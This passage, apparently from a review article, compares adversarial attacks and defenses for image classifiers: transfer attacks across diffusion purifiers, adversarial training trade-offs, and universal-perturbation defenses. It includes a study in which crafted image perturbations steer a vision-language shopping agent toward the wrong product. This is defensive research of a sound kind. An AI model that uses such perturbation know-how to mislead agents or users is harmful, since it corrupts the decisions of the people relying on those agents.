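### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

Akhtar and colleagues hoped to protect the PRN by keeping it secret, and the owner of a diffusion purifier might hope to do the same. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested attacks by someone who has the classifier but not the purifier. They computed perturbations against a quick three-step diffusion purifier followed by an ordinary ResNet-50, using 40 PGD steps and five EOT samples. They then tried the perturbed images, unchanged, on eight other purifiers in front of the same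 ResNet-50.

At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that every system had labeled correctly before the attack. Three of the eight targets used simple defenses, namely a mean filter, noise with Gaussian smoothing, and JPEG compression. Even if those three had failed on every image, the five diffusion purifiers would still have failed about 69% of the time on average. Hiding which purifier is in use therefore offers little protection once the attacker knows the classifier and guesses the type of defense.

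Purifiers appear much more effective when the attacker does not expect them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, the November 2026 study of an AI agent that shops on web pages, compared a diffusion purifier with JPEG compression, reduced color levels and random noise. The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose one of five products. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product with a visible perturbation of up to 64/255, optimized to survive resizing and compression.

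On 60 attacked pages, the diffusion purifier kept accuracy at 85.0%. The simple transformations kept at most 40.0% at settings that lowered clean accuracy by no more than the purifier did, about 3 points. JPEG compression achieved that 40.0%, but its accuracy fell to 8.3% under the adaptive attack described earlier. The purifier's 85.0% was also measured against an attacker who ignored the defense, so it does not measure accuracy against one who plans for it.

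The same study found that adding more noise to the regions that matter most to the model gave no more robustness than a uniform noise level. Prakash and colleagues' activation map also made little difference. Resolution had a much larger effect. Shrinking the image to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, compared with a drop of 4.0 points at full resolution.

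### Changing the classifier

In several of these experiments, the classifier mattered more than the preprocessing. Wang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD at 4/255 on ImageNet classifiers with no preprocessing. The attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every image. On four adversarially trained networks, it succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images, again counting only those that all the networks had labeled correctly. A longer attack would raise those rates somewhat, but the gap between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks is very large.

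Adversarial training requires retraining the network and makes it less accurate on clean images, drawbacks that preprocessing was supposed to avoid. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.0% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. But the best purifiers also reduce clean accuracy. CRDR at high realism lowers a ResNet-50's to about 62%. For comparison, Räber and colleagues list an adversarially trained ImageNet network that is 62.4% accurate on clean images and 33.2% accurate under PGD at 4/255. CRDR's accuracy under attack is about 36% when the attack takes ten steps and 19% when it takes 400.

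Defending against universal perturbations alone may require less drastic changes. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) observes that a universal perturbation tends to make a few features dominate the network's hidden layers, causing abnormal entropy there. The method fine-tunes the classifier so that many features contribute to each prediction. The paper reports much lower attack success with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

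Such a network has to face new perturbations computed after the fine-tuning, a test that VGG-F failed when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained it.
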